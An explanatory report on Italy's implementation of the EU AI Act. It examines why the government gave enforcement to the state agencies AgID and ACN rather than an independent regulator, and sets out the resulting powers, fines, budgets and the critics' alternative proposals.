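# Italy's choice of AgID and ACN over an independent regulator for the EU AI Act

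## What the AI Act asks for and how Italy divided the powers

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply directly in every member state and take effect in stages. It bans a short list of practices. It places strict duties on high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses or products that the Act lists as able to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as hiring, lending or policing. For some other systems it requires only disclosure, such as telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the large models on which chatbots run. Authorities named by each member state enforce most of the rest.

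Italy named the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which works on digital public services, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). Both are government agencies rather than independent authorities, which in Italian law are public bodies that take no direction from the government. The competition authority (AGCM) and the data protection authority (the Garante) have that status. The Garante, digital-rights groups, the opposition, several legal scholars and the Commission questioned whether government agencies are independent enough for the job.

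### Two kinds of authority

The AI Act is modelled on the EU product-safety law that covers lifts, toys and medical devices, with one set of checks before a product goes on sale and another afterwards.

A high-risk system must be shown to meet the Act's requirements before it is sold. Often the provider, the firm that develops the system and markets it under its own name, may do this itself. In other cases it must use a notified body, an outside organisation officially approved to carry out the check. The notifying authority grants that approval, monitors the organisations that hold it and can withdraw it. The authority does not normally examine AI systems itself.

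The market surveillance authority, the one that matters for most companies, deals with systems already on the market or in use. It inspects them, demands documents, orders the firm responsible to correct or withdraw a faulty system, and imposes fines.

Every country needs both because the single market relies on each state's checks. A certificate from a notified body in Milan is valid in Helsinki, and a dangerous system that Italian inspectors miss can circulate anywhere in the Union. Article 70(1) of the Act therefore requires each member state to name at least one authority of each kind, though a single body may hold both roles. The deadline for naming them was 2 August 2025. Article 70(1) also requires the authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The main legal question in the Italian dispute is how much structural independence this wording requires.

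### From the 2024 bill to the 2026 decree

The government had settled on AgID and ACN well before that deadline, naming them in Article 18 of its 2024 bill on artificial intelligence. The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies passed it with changes on 25 June, which sent it back to the Senate as bill 1146-B. The Senate gave final approval on 17 September 2025, and the bill became Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025), described Italy as the first member state with a comprehensive AI law of its own.

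Article 20 of the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) makes AgID the notifying authority, and ACN the market surveillance authority and single contact point for the EU. It also gives AgID the task of promoting the development of AI, reserves a role for the three financial supervisors, and sets up a Coordination Committee at the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the prime minister's office. It does not set out inspection procedures or scales of fines, which Parliament left to the government. Article 24 allowed the government to legislate on these by decree within twelve months, or by 10 October 2026 according to the compliance vendor GLACIS.

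On 10 June 2026 the Council of Ministers gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees, according to the communiqué reproduced in ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026). Government Act 421, on market surveillance, set out the authorities' powers and also included a good deal about AI in schools and vocational training. Government Act 418 dealt with police use of AI and with criminal and civil liability, and became Decree 160/2026 in September. Act 421 became Decree 179/2026. According to Studio Cataldi's legal commentary *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (November 2026), the government issued it on 7 October, the Gazzetta published it on 8 October, two days before the deadline, and it entered into force on 23 October.

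The draft decree had 51 articles when Garante Privacy (2026) reviewed it in July. The final decree has 54, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), a notice of an article in the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore. Studio Cataldi's account of how Articles 4 to 17 of the final decree divide the powers matches the June draft, the Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo*, article for article. The finer details of those powers, and everything in this report on fines and the testing scheme, come from the draft, so the final wording, figures and later article numbers may differ.

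### Who holds which power

| Body | Role | What falls to it | Articles in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgID | Notifying authority | Approving, auditing, suspending and removing notified bodies | 4, 13 |
| ACN | General market surveillance authority; EU contact point | AI systems that no other authority in this table covers, with inspections, corrective orders and fines | 5, 6, 14–16 |
| Bank of Italy | Market surveillance authority | High-risk systems in lending and other services under the banking code | 5, 17 |
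| CONSOB (securities regulator) | Market surveillance authority | High-risk systems in investment services | 5, 17 |
| IVASS (insurance supervisor) | Market surveillance authority | High-risk systems in insurance | 5, 17 |
| Garante | Market surveillance authority | High-risk systems in the areas of Article 74(8) of the AI Act: law enforcement, migration and borders, justice and democratic processes, including biometrics in those fields | 5 |
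| AgID and ACN jointly | Managers of the regulatory sandbox | Supervised testing of new systems | 26–28 |

ACN has the largest share because it covers whatever is not assigned to another authority. The financial supervisors and the Garante cover only high-risk systems in their own fields. If a bank uses an AI system outside the financial supervisors' remit, ACN is in charge and cooperates with them under Article 9 of the draft. ACN and the Garante also cooperate under that article on systems used in policing or the courts that are not high-risk. For products that already have a safety regulator, such as medical devices or machinery, ACN and that regulator carry out surveillance jointly under Article 8.

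The draft gives ACN the inspection powers in the AI Act and the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, including unannounced visits. ACN can open a case on its own initiative or after a report of a serious incident, a complaint that is not plainly unfounded, or a tip from another authority. It can then act against a system that presents a risk or that a provider has wrongly classed as not high-risk. It can work with the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police.

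Article 15 leaves the procedure for ACN's inspections and corrective measures to a decree that the prime minister issues on ACN's proposal. The financial supervisors, by contrast, may issue their own implementing rules under Article 17. The Coordination Committee may give the authorities common guidance on the cooperation agreements they sign and the guidelines they publish. Under Law 132/2025, the committee consists of the directors general of AgID and ACN and the head of the prime minister's department for digital transformation. The financial supervisors join when the committee discusses matters within their remit.

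The committee is more directly involved in the sandbox, a controlled environment required by the AI Act where firms can develop and test a system under the authorities' supervision before selling it. In the draft, AgID and ACN run the sandbox through an operating group with equal numbers from each agency, which examines applications, selects projects and monitors the tests. The committee sets the testing priorities and the order in which firms are admitted, with precedence for small companies and start-ups. Separate sandboxes can follow for systems with both civilian and military uses, after consultation with the Ministry of Defence, and for AI in the courts, after consultation with the Ministry of Justice.

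### Fines

The draft caps the fine for each kind of breach at a fixed sum or a percentage of the firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Fixed ceiling | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Providers' duties for high-risk systems, including incident reporting | €15 million | 3% |
| Duties of authorised representatives | €12 million | 2% |
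| Duties of importers | €10 million | 2% |
| Misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Duties of distributors | €7 million | 1% |
| Transparency duties | €5 million | 1.5% |
| Duties of notified bodies | €3 million | 1.5% |
| Duties of deployers (organisations that use a system) | €1 million | 0.5% |

The top line matches the AI Act. A company with a turnover of €1 billion that ran a banned system would face a ceiling of €70 million, since 7% of its turnover exceeds €35 million. Article 99(4) of the Act sets a single ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches by providers, representatives, importers, distributors, deployers and notified bodies, and for breaches of the transparency rules. Further down, the Italian draft keeps that ceiling for providers and lowers it for everyone else. The cut is largest for deployers, such as an employer or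 a hospital that misuses a high-risk system, whose fixed ceiling is a fifteenth of the European one.

Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two ceilings instead of the higher, and the limits for individuals are half those in the table. For minor breaches, an authority may order the firm to stop instead of fining it, or publish a statement naming the firm and describing the breach. A firm that ignores such an order can be fined up to a third more than it would have been for the original breach, within the same ceilings. Money from fines goes through the state budget back to the agency that imposed them, with priority for its AI work.

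### What the authorities can enforce now

Much of this system has little to enforce yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744 del Parlamento europeo e del Consiglio*, 2026), which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for stand-alone systems in listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. Those for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028, also later than planned. The recitals attribute the delay partly to missing technical standards and partly to member states' slowness in setting up their national governance. Italy was among the slow states, as its decree on powers arrived fourteen months after the deadline for naming authorities.

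The original bans, which cover practices including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025. On 2 December 2026 the EU added a ban on systems for making non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material (Tremolada, 2026, *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?*). The recitals of the Omnibus extend the new ban to systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate this material and lack reasonable safeguards, even if the provider did not intend that use.

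Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Fabi's *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii* (2026). Providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking synthetic content, a grace period that has now ended. So for now, ACN's work under the Act consists mostly of enforcing bans and labelling rules.

### Four cases

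A software company that sells a tool for screening CVs would answer to ACN, because hiring is on the high-risk list and no specialised authority covers it. If the buyer is a bank, ACN still supervises the tool, because recruiting staff is not a financial service, though it would cooperate with the Bank of Italy. The company's main duties begin in December 2027. If it is a small firm with a turnover of €40 million, the maximum fine for breaching them would be €1.2 million, or 3% of turnover, because small firms face the lower of the two possible limits. A version that claimed to read candidates' emotions from video interviews could fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work, which already applies, so ACN could act before 2027.

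The Bank of Italy would oversee the same bank's credit-scoring model, since it already supervises the lender, and would follow its ordinary sanctions procedure. CONSOB would be responsible instead if the model were used for investment advice, and IVASS if it were used for insurance pricing. A customer who believes the bank broke the AI Act in refusing a loan could also use the existing out-of-court scheme for banking disputes. The high-risk duties for this model also don't apply until December 2027. Data protection law already applies, and the Garante enforces it against banks.

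The Garante replaces ACN as the supervisor of face recognition systems used by the police. The AI Act generally forbids police to use real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with narrow exceptions that each state may choose to use. Italy chose to use them in Decree 160/2026, which regulates police use of AI (Fragala, *Italy's AI framework*). The police may use real-time biometric identification with authorisation from a judicial authority, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The judicial authority therefore decides whether the police may use the technique, while the Garante supervises the high-risk system itself. If such a system needs an outside check before the police adopt it, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body under Article 43 of the AI Act (2024 text),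 so the Garante would carry out that check as well.

Last, a testing company that wants to certify AI systems applies to AgID. The agency assesses whether the company has the competence and the independence from its clients that the Act requires, and may call on Italy's national accreditation body for help. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects, the company can start work after two weeks with an accreditation certificate, or after two months with other evidence. AgID then conducts periodic and extraordinary audits at the company's expense, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the company's status after giving it a chance to respond. Testing companies may have little work at first, because providers of hiring tools and credit models can assess their own systems under the AI Act, and the duties for AI inside regulated products, where outside certification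 is more common, do not begin until August 2028.

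## The government's case for two state agencies

Alessio Butti, undersecretary for innovation at the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, has argued publicly for AgID and ACN since April 2024, mostly on the grounds of political responsibility and the agencies' skills. He belongs to Fratelli d'Italia, the largest party in the governing coalition, and oversees the department for digital transformation, whose head sits on the Coordination Committee. The government gave a drier version of the case in the reports it attached to the draft decree in 2026, where it also had to show that the agencies could do the work without extra money.

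### What Butti said

Butti announced the choice at an AI conference run by the publisher Class Editori, before the AI Act entered into force. According to Class Editori's report of 17 April 2024, he said the coming bill would give the two agencies a "driving role" and would not create a new regulator for AI. His reasons were that Italy perhaps needed to promote AI more than regulate it at that stage, and that AgID and ACN had specialised skills.

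The journalist wrote in the same article that the idea of giving the job to the Garante was fading for good, and recalled that the Garante had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023. In his reported remarks, Butti did not criticize the Garante or claim that it would put data protection ahead of innovation. His remarks therefore do not show that the government wanted to avoid a privacy regulator with a record of stopping AI products.

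Butti came closest to explaining his preference on 10 October 2025, the day Law 132/2025 came into force. In *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, an interview for the newspaper Il Giornale, Astorri asked him why the government had picked AgID and ACN rather than another body. Butti called it "a political choice" to appoint two agencies within the Presidency that had specific skills. He said that AgID was already bringing AI into public administration, that ACN already dealt with cybersecurity, and that both would continue and expand this work. Authorities such as AGCOM, the communications regulator, would keep their existing powers. He added that Spain had made a similar choice, though it had set up a new agency for the purpose.

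Spain gives Butti a precedent for using an agency, but it supports only part of his position, because Spain also decided that AI needed its own body, an option he had ruled out in 2024. In his answer, he also conceded that Italy had alternatives. He did not claim that EU law or technical necessity pointed to these two agencies, so a different majority could choose differently.

In 2024 he had put promoting AI ahead of regulating it, but over those eighteen months he came to present regulation as a way to promote it. Da Rold's *Butti*, in the weekly Panorama, reported that by 1 October 2025 he was arguing that AI needed limits because both its risks and its potential were enormous. He said that critics who saw only red tape made him smile, and that clear rules and predictable timing would help small firms and start-ups get from prototype to market faster.

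### Technical checks and questions of rights

None of these interviews contains a direct reply to the charge that the agencies lack independence. Butti comes closest in *I vantaggi dell'"AI Act"*, Roncoroni's interview with him on 20 September 2025 for a newspaper in the Como area. Asked who would step in if someone misused AI, Butti said it depended on the violation, an arrangement he called "technical governance". ACN would handle the security of systems and breaches of technical duties. The Garante and other competent authorities would handle personal data, transparency and discrimination, and sector regulators would cover their own fields. Police and the judiciary would deal with crimes such as deepfake fraud.

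If the work divided this way, ACN's place within the Presidency would matter less. ACN would judge whether systems resist tampering, which is mostly a question of engineering. Bodies that the government does not direct would handle the questions on which it might prefer a particular answer.

However, the decree makes ACN responsible for both transparency duties and hiring tools, although discrimination is one of the main worries about such tools. The Garante can still examine how a hiring tool handles personal data. Parliament did not treat the subject as purely technical either. The committee record of the Camera dei deputati (2025), the lower house, summarises Article 1 of the bill as recognising a need to monitor AI's effects on fundamental rights as well as its economic and social risks. Butti's phrase fits AgID's vetting of certifiers much better than it does ACN's job.

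### The skills the agencies already have

The skills argument is easier to test because the government spelled it out in the explanatory and technical reports printed with the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026).

AgID already has a unit that approves and supervises providers of electronic identity and of trust services, such as electronic signatures. The government called this work substantially analogous to AgID's new tasks. The comparison is good because in both jobs the agency checks whether an outside organisation has the competence and procedures to vouch for something, and keeps checking after approval.

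In choosing ACN, the government pointed to its existing inspection structures and to functions similar to the new ones. ACN can also use its existing procedure for imposing fines, whereas AgID must write a regulation to set up its own. Article 14 of the draft also gives ACN the task of organising the national registration of AI systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply. ACN coordinates with the prime minister's military adviser on that information. Its experience protecting these networks from attack helps it judge the AI used to run them, but is less obviously useful for judging whether a hiring tool treats women fairly, which ACN must also do.

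The agencies spoke cautiously while the bill was pending. Nunzia Ciardi, ACN's deputy director general, told the Class Editori conference that ACN would have a role in checking products that reach the market, if Parliament confirmed it. Massimiliano Pucciarelli of AgID spoke at an event recorded in *AI Act quali prospettive per l'Italia*, a document from CINI, the Italian universities' computing consortium. He said it was too early for predictions and that AgID was waiting for Parliament. But he pointed to AgID's record of working on innovation inside and outside the public sector since its creation, and said it had included AI in its three-year plan for government computing. He also stressed that AgID worked with all the national regulators.

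The government also claimed in the explanatory report that letting the authorities issue their own implementing rules would give the system flexibility and speed in a fast-moving field. This claim fits the financial supervisors better than ACN, which may issue guidelines and set its own complaints procedure but must wait for the prime minister's decree on inspections. The sandbox needs a joint decree from the heads of AgID and ACN. Choosing existing agencies saved Italy the time needed to set up a new one, but many of the rules still had to be issued.

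### A matter for government

The phrase "a political choice" implies an argument about responsibility, though Butti has not set it out in full. AI policy involves public money, national security and the running of the state's own offices. Voters hold the government responsible for all three, so by this argument the bodies that carry out the policy should be closely tied to the government.

Several of his statements fit this argument. He described a national AI strategy that the Presidency updates every two years, with an annual report to Parliament. He told Astorri that the law's one billion euros for AI and related fields would go mainly to young Italian start-ups and should help create a national champion. When the Council of Ministers approved the draft decrees on 10 June, Federica Meta (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, il governo vara la cornice italiana*, quoted him as saying that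 AI "serves the Republic and does not replace the Republic".

The argument for keeping AI policy under political control is strong for strategy and spending, because an unelected regulator should not decide where a billion euros goes. It is not enough to decide who should inspect products and fine firms. That work means applying fixed rules to a particular firm, and a government that has invested in a national champion has an interest in how that firm's inspection turns out.

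### What Parliament did with the choice

The coalition used its majority to keep both agencies in the text from the 2024 bill to the final law, so no amendment to give their role to an independent body passed.

The draft decree gave Parliament a second but limited chance for scrutiny. The law had already named the agencies, so the decree could set their powers but could not replace them. Luca Ciriani, the minister for relations with Parliament, sent the draft to the Senate on 3 July 2026 and asked the committees to treat it as urgent. His letter acknowledged that four opinions were still missing. Two were due from AgID and ACN, which would have to carry out the decree, and the others from the Garante and from the body that represents regions and local authorities.

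On 29 July the Chamber's transport and productive activities committees gave a favourable opinion with observations, according to *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a note from the builders' association ANCE. ANCE, which had testified a week earlier, welcomed the attention to small firms and to European Digital Innovation Hubs, EU-backed centres that help companies adopt new technology.

### New duties without new money

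The budget is the hardest test of the capacity argument. Law 132/2025 requires the authorities to manage with the staff, equipment and money they already have, and Article 51 of the draft repeats the rule. The technical report, in which the government explains how it will pay for a measure, describes different arrangements for each body.

| Body | How it pays for its AI Act work |
|---|---|
| AgID | Existing staff and money, with some staff moved to the new tasks; the organisations it supervises pay for its checks |
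| ACN | Existing staff and state funding; firms repay the cost of checks on products that turn out not to comply |
| Bank of Italy | Its own autonomous budget |
| CONSOB and IVASS | Contributions from the firms they supervise |

AgID and ACN depend much more on state funding than the financial supervisors, which can raise or allocate money themselves. AgID can charge for audits whatever their result, but ACN recovers its costs only when a product fails, so it pays for inspections that find nothing wrong. The prime minister must set the rates in a further decree, which the draft required within ninety days of the main decree's entry into force. If the final text kept that deadline, it expires in January 2027.

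The government had been franker about AgID in an earlier draft of the technical report (*Relazione tecnica*), from June 2026. There it acknowledged that AgID's staff and money remained limited, which forced the agency to keep setting priorities, and that the need for more of both had come up several times before as AgID's duties grew. It still thought AgID could absorb the new work gradually, because the agency already had the skills "at least in part".

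The matching passage in the July version contains no such admission. The government wrote of highly specialised staff and of reallocating existing resources, but it gave no staff number for AgID and mentioned no new hiring, so the June warning probably still holds. To show that the new tasks fit AgID's existing ones, the drafters cited Article 7 of Decree-Law 82/2021, which is the law that founded ACN. They had apparently copied the reference from the paragraph on ACN. The error suggests that nobody checked this part of the argument very carefully, though it does not prove that the tasks are a bad fit.

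ACN is in a better position than AgID. Its funding and staff have grown steadily since its creation in 2021, and a September 2025 decree allows it up to 669 employees in 2026. That limit covers the whole agency, which works mainly on cybersecurity. The government did not say how many of those employees would work on AI, so it is hard to tell whether ACN can inspect ten systems a year or several hundred.

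The law provides a billion euros for promoting AI in industry but no money for supervising it. The two kinds of spending differ, since the billion is mostly financing for companies while supervision needs salaries every year, but the allocation still matches the order of priorities Butti gave in April 2024.

The government partly addressed the staff shortage. Article 43 of the draft lets the authorities borrow professors, researchers and technical staff from universities and public research bodies, with their consent, for up to three years. It also provides for reference centres to supply the sandbox with academic expertise, modelled on the expert centres that support Italy's civil protection system. In the explanatory report, the government reasoned that the responsible authority must remain public but needs outside technical capacity. However, these measures mainly help the sandbox, and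 a secondment cannot outlast the testing period for which the authority requested it. For inspections, ACN can call on the customs agency and the local offices of product-safety regulators, whose staff know more about products and borders than about machine learning.

The postponement of the high-risk duties gives both agencies some time. Extra money would have to come from a separate measure, such as a budget law. ACN has received funding increases that way before, but the government said in June that AgID was still waiting for an increase.

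## The case for an independent regulator and the role the Garante kept

The critics agreed that the body enforcing the AI Act should not take direction from ministers, but disagreed about which one it should be. The Garante wanted the job. A coalition of digital-rights groups wanted to divide it between a new authority and AGCM, the competition authority. Three opposition senators drafted a bill for a new authority covering AI and neurotechnologies (devices that record or stimulate brain activity). Parliament chose none of these, although the Garante was given supervision of high-risk AI in policing, borders, justice and democratic processes.

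### The Garante's claim to the whole job

The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote to the presidents of both chambers of parliament and to Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni on 25 March 2024, about three weeks before Butti announced the choice of AgID and ACN. His *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a* (2024) asked them to consider the Garante as supervisor for the entire AI Act. Under this proposal, the government would still promote AI in general and keep the power to issue secondary rules.

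He argued that AI affects fundamental rights so deeply and in so many fields that its supervisors need strict independence, which the Garante already had. The Garante also had experience with automated decisions, because the EU's general data protection law (GDPR) restricts decisions made about a person without human involvement.

He then pointed out that the AI Act already reserves some areas for data protection authorities, so Italy would have to involve the Garante in any case. He overstated the point by calling them the only authorities with such a reservation, since Article 74(6) gives financial supervisors a similar role for AI used by banks and insurers. But he could also cite a 2021 joint opinion in which the EU's data protection bodies recommended the same solution for every member state.

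His most practical argument was that a separate AI authority's work would overlap with the Garante's. Most AI systems process personal data, so the Garante would examine them under data protection law whoever enforced the AI Act. With two authorities, companies and public offices would face two sets of procedures, and the authorities would argue over who was responsible.

The shared oversight of CV-screening tools shows that the overlap is real. But the argument covers only systems that use personal data, a limit Stanzione acknowledged. It does not apply to software that detects turbine faults, for example. Product-safety regulators and financial supervisors would also have kept their roles, so putting the Garante in charge would have reduced the overlap without ending it.

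The Garante had an interest in the outcome because it was asking for more power, so its arguments need checking. Some of them hold up. The weakest is its claim that it already had the necessary competence. Stanzione cited the Garante's work on automated decisions but gave no figures for its technical staff or for how many systems it could inspect.

### What the Garante got

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali gave the government's bill a favourable opinion, with conditions, on 2 August (*Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe*, 2024). It took note of the government's choice and restated the March letter and what it had told two Senate committees on 24 July. However, most of its requests now concerned a smaller role for itself alongside the two agencies.

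Stanzione returned to these requests in May 2025 in a memorandum to the Chamber of Deputies, *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, where he complained that nobody had taken up the Garante's earlier remarks. He repeated the narrower requests but no longer asked for the full regulatory role. He also softened his position on real-time biometric identification, such as live face recognition by police. In 2024 the Garante had wanted to authorise its use, but now he asked only that the law name an authority to do so.

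| Request | When the Garante made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the whole AI Act | March 2024, restated in August 2024 | Law 132/2025 names AgID and ACN |
| Supervising high-risk systems in the areas of Article 74(8) | August 2024, May 2025 | Decree 179/2026 gives it this role |
| Authorising real-time biometric identification by police | March and August 2024 | Decree 160/2026 gives this to the judicial authority |
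| A seat on the Coordination Committee | August 2024, May 2025 | Law 132/2025 gives it no seat |
| Exchanging case files with AgID and ACN | August 2024, May 2025 | Partly met: the draft decree requires arrangements for sharing information |
| Involvement in the sandbox | August 2024, May 2025 | The draft decree left it out |

The Garante's only request that clearly succeeded was for the areas that the AI Act itself reserves to data protection authorities. Where Italy had a free choice, the Garante got little of what it asked for. It did not secure even a minor drafting change. It wanted the rule on children's consent to refer to the data protection code, so that any later change to the age limit would apply automatically, but the final law in the Gazzetta Ufficiale still fixes the age at fourteen.

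The Garante's lack of a seat on the committee matters in practice because the committee sets the sandbox's priorities and may give the authorities common guidance. The draft decree protects the Garante's powers from interference by the committee, but the Garante would be in a stronger position if it took part in the committee's decisions.

### The coalition's new authority

The digital-rights groups Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes agreed with the Garante that the AI regulator should be independent, but thought AI was too broad a subject for a data protection authority. Their proposal, *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell’Autorità Nazionale per l’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), argued that AI also raises questions of safety, ethics and economic policy. They first published it in March 2024 and updated it in January 2025, by which time they belonged to a wider network that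 included Amnesty International Italia.

Their original plan was for a single new authority. They argued that an existing body would bring its old priorities and a full workload. AgID, for example, was already busy with electronic health records, digital identity and the European digital wallet. A new authority could hire social scientists as well as engineers, and keep a public register of the algorithms that government offices use.

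AgID and ACN carry out government policy, and the prime minister's office has discretion over who leads them. The coalition wanted Parliament to choose the new regulator's board through a transparent procedure, for terms longer than the life of a parliament. Its model was the anti-corruption authority, whose board serves six years and cannot be reappointed, while a parliament normally lasts five. Officials appointed on those terms have less reason to worry about displeasing the government that will decide on the next appointment.

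During the Senate hearings on the government's bill, the network proposed instead that a new independent authority act as notifying authority and that AGCM take on market surveillance. The groups reasoned that AGCM was already independent and supervised markets. AGCM knows how to investigate and fine large companies, but it deals with matters such as cartels and misleading advertising, not technical checks on products, so it would have needed people who could test AI systems.

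The split is also hard to reconcile with the groups' earlier warning against fragmentation. It would have created a new institution for the narrower job of vetting certifiers and given inspections and fines to an authority that had other duties. Yet the January 2025 update ends by again calling for a new authority as the reference point for AI governance in general. The coalition made a better case for independent appointments than for any particular division of the work.

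Later that year, *Garantire i diritti nell'era dell'IA* (Sacchetto and Carrer 2025), a paper for two of the groups, Hermes Center and The Good Lobby, proposed a complaints procedure for people to use under the government's system. The procedure, modelled on the GDPR, would specify what a complaint to ACN must contain, allow expert reports during the investigation, and let people challenge the result in court.

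They also asked the government to list the Garante, AGCM and the communications regulator AGCOM as authorities protecting fundamental rights under Article 77 of the AI Act. Listed authorities can demand the documentation of high-risk systems. Italy missed the 2 November 2024 deadline for sending its list to the Commission and, according to Sacchetto and Carrer, still had not sent it by the end of July 2025. Listing the three authorities would give them a way to examine systems that ACN supervises without requiring a new institution.

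### The opposition's bill

Senators Basso, Nicita and Sensi drew on the coalition's proposal when drafting bill 1245, but kept the idea of a single authority. The Senato della Repubblica's *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l’intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* would let the authority carry out inspections, impose fines and vet certifiers. The authority would be based in Genoa and act as a single point of contact for citizens and companies. AgID, ACN and the Garante would have to cooperate with it.

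The most unusual feature is that its president and two other members would be drawn at random from people who answered a call for applications published by the prime minister's office. Anyone who had held elected political office in the previous five years would be ineligible, as would former board members of other independent authorities. Members would serve one five-year term. For three years afterwards they could not work for companies that the authority had investigated or regulated individually.

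A lottery prevents the government from choosing a loyal candidate, but it does not ensure that the person drawn is competent. The bill requires proven competence but does not name anyone to check this before the draw. With only three members on the board, one poor appointment would matter a lot. The government could dismiss the board if it seriously and persistently broke the law or stopped functioning, but only with a favourable opinion from two-thirds of the members of the relevant parliamentary committees.

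The bill is stronger on funding. The authority would start with 50 permanent staff and could grow to 100. Its budget would be €10 million in 2025 and €15 million a year from 2026. A levy of 0.035% on the turnover of digital service providers with a turnover above €50 million would fund this. A company with a turnover of €1 billion would pay €350,000 a year, and raising €15 million would require a combined turnover of about €43 billion. AgID and ACN, by contrast, received no new money for their tasks under the Act.

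Revenue from fines would go to a fund for improving the government's digital systems, so the authority would gain nothing by fining companies more heavily. The draft of Decree 179/2026 instead returns the money to the agency that imposed the fine.

As under the government's plan, the bill's new authority would promote AI and encourage partnerships between public bodies and companies. Its independence would protect it from ministers, but it would still have to promote the industry it regulates.

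### How much independence would help

Rabitti and Bassan (2024), two law professors at Roma Tre University, took a position between the government and its critics in *L’applicazione dell’AI Act in Italia e la tutela del consumatore*. They accepted AgID as notifying authority because vetting certifiers requires only technical judgment, but they considered independence more important for market surveillance. They reported that the Garante was the alternative to ACN that legal scholars favoured most.

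They nonetheless regarded ACN as a legitimate choice if the law treats security as the main concern. Under their plan, ACN alone would check the security of AI systems and advise other authorities on request. The authority for each field would then judge the consequences. If an algorithm helped companies fix prices, for example, the competition authority would deal with it. Unlike the decree, this plan would limit ACN to the work it knows best.

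Rabitti and Bassan also pointed out that Italian independent authorities have sometimes fought each other in court for more than a decade over who was responsible for what. They wanted the law to set the boundaries in advance. Moving market surveillance to the Garante or AGCM would not by itself have prevented such disputes, because either authority's responsibilities would still border on those of other regulators.

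They also noted that the EU had placed its own AI Office inside the Commission instead of creating a separate agency. This partly supports the government's case, but the AI Office supervises the companies behind general-purpose models, while ACN may have to inspect companies that its own government supports. ACN also uses AI for national security, and the bill exempted that use from the new law. A regulator with these ties to the government needs stronger protection from it than one that only inspects products.

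In *Italy's Constitutional Gamble*, an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Paolanti (2025) raised concerns about accountability under the new law but put most weight on capacity. Paolanti linked the choice of AgID and ACN to an industrial policy meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and warned that such national priorities could fragment the European market. Paolanti argued that the Italian model's success would depend on administrative capacity, expertise and political will, and that the law might remain an aspiration without significant investment in the two agencies.

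The alternatives should also be judged on expertise and independence. An independent authority without engineers would have to rely on what companies told it about their systems, while a well-staffed agency could find faults in a system but hesitate to act against a company the government favoured. The opposition's bill deals with both problems better than the other proposals because it provides staff and money and limits political appointments, though its lottery also carries risks.

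Formal independence does not guarantee impartiality either. Under Italy's data protection code, each chamber of Parliament elects two of the Garante's four board members for a single seven-year term. The government cannot give them instructions, but political parties still choose them. The official record of the August 2024 opinion lists all four members as taking part: Stanzione, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza. The record of the July 2026 opinion lists only the first three. These attendance records do not show why Scorza was absent or whether the board had become less effective.

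### The Garante's work under the decree

According to Studio Cataldi, the final decree left the areas covered by Article 74(8) to the Garante. These include tools that help police assess evidence, officials examine asylum applications and judges research the law, as well as systems intended to influence how people vote. The EU postponed the duties for such systems, so the Garante has little high-risk supervision to do yet.

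The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, has a secondary role in overseeing live face recognition. The AI Act requires the police to notify it when they use the technology, so the Garante will learn where and how often they do, but it cannot approve or refuse each request.

The Garante's older powers under data protection law matter more for now. When it presented its annual report on 2 July 2026, it described its 2025 work on relational AI, deepfakes and AI in schools, according to Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026). It can use those powers in these areas whether or not ACN supervises the same products under the AI Act.

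Later that month the Garante gave two opinions on the government's draft decrees, which together covered training, high-risk systems and police use of biometrics, according to Dosi (2026), in *AI Act, il Garante Privacy interviene sui decreti attuativi*. In the opinion that concerns its new powers, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2026), dated 14 July, the Garante found the draft broadly consistent with the AI Act and did not repeat its claim to the whole regulatory role. This does not mean it had accepted the government's view, since the decree could not reverse the choice made in Law 132/2025.

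The Garante attached four conditions to its favourable opinion. The draft gave AgID, ACN and the financial supervisors the power to issue guidelines, and the Garante wanted the same power in its own areas. It also wanted the decree to refer to its existing procedure for fines under the data protection code, including the rule on where the money goes. The draft already let other independent authorities use their own procedures.

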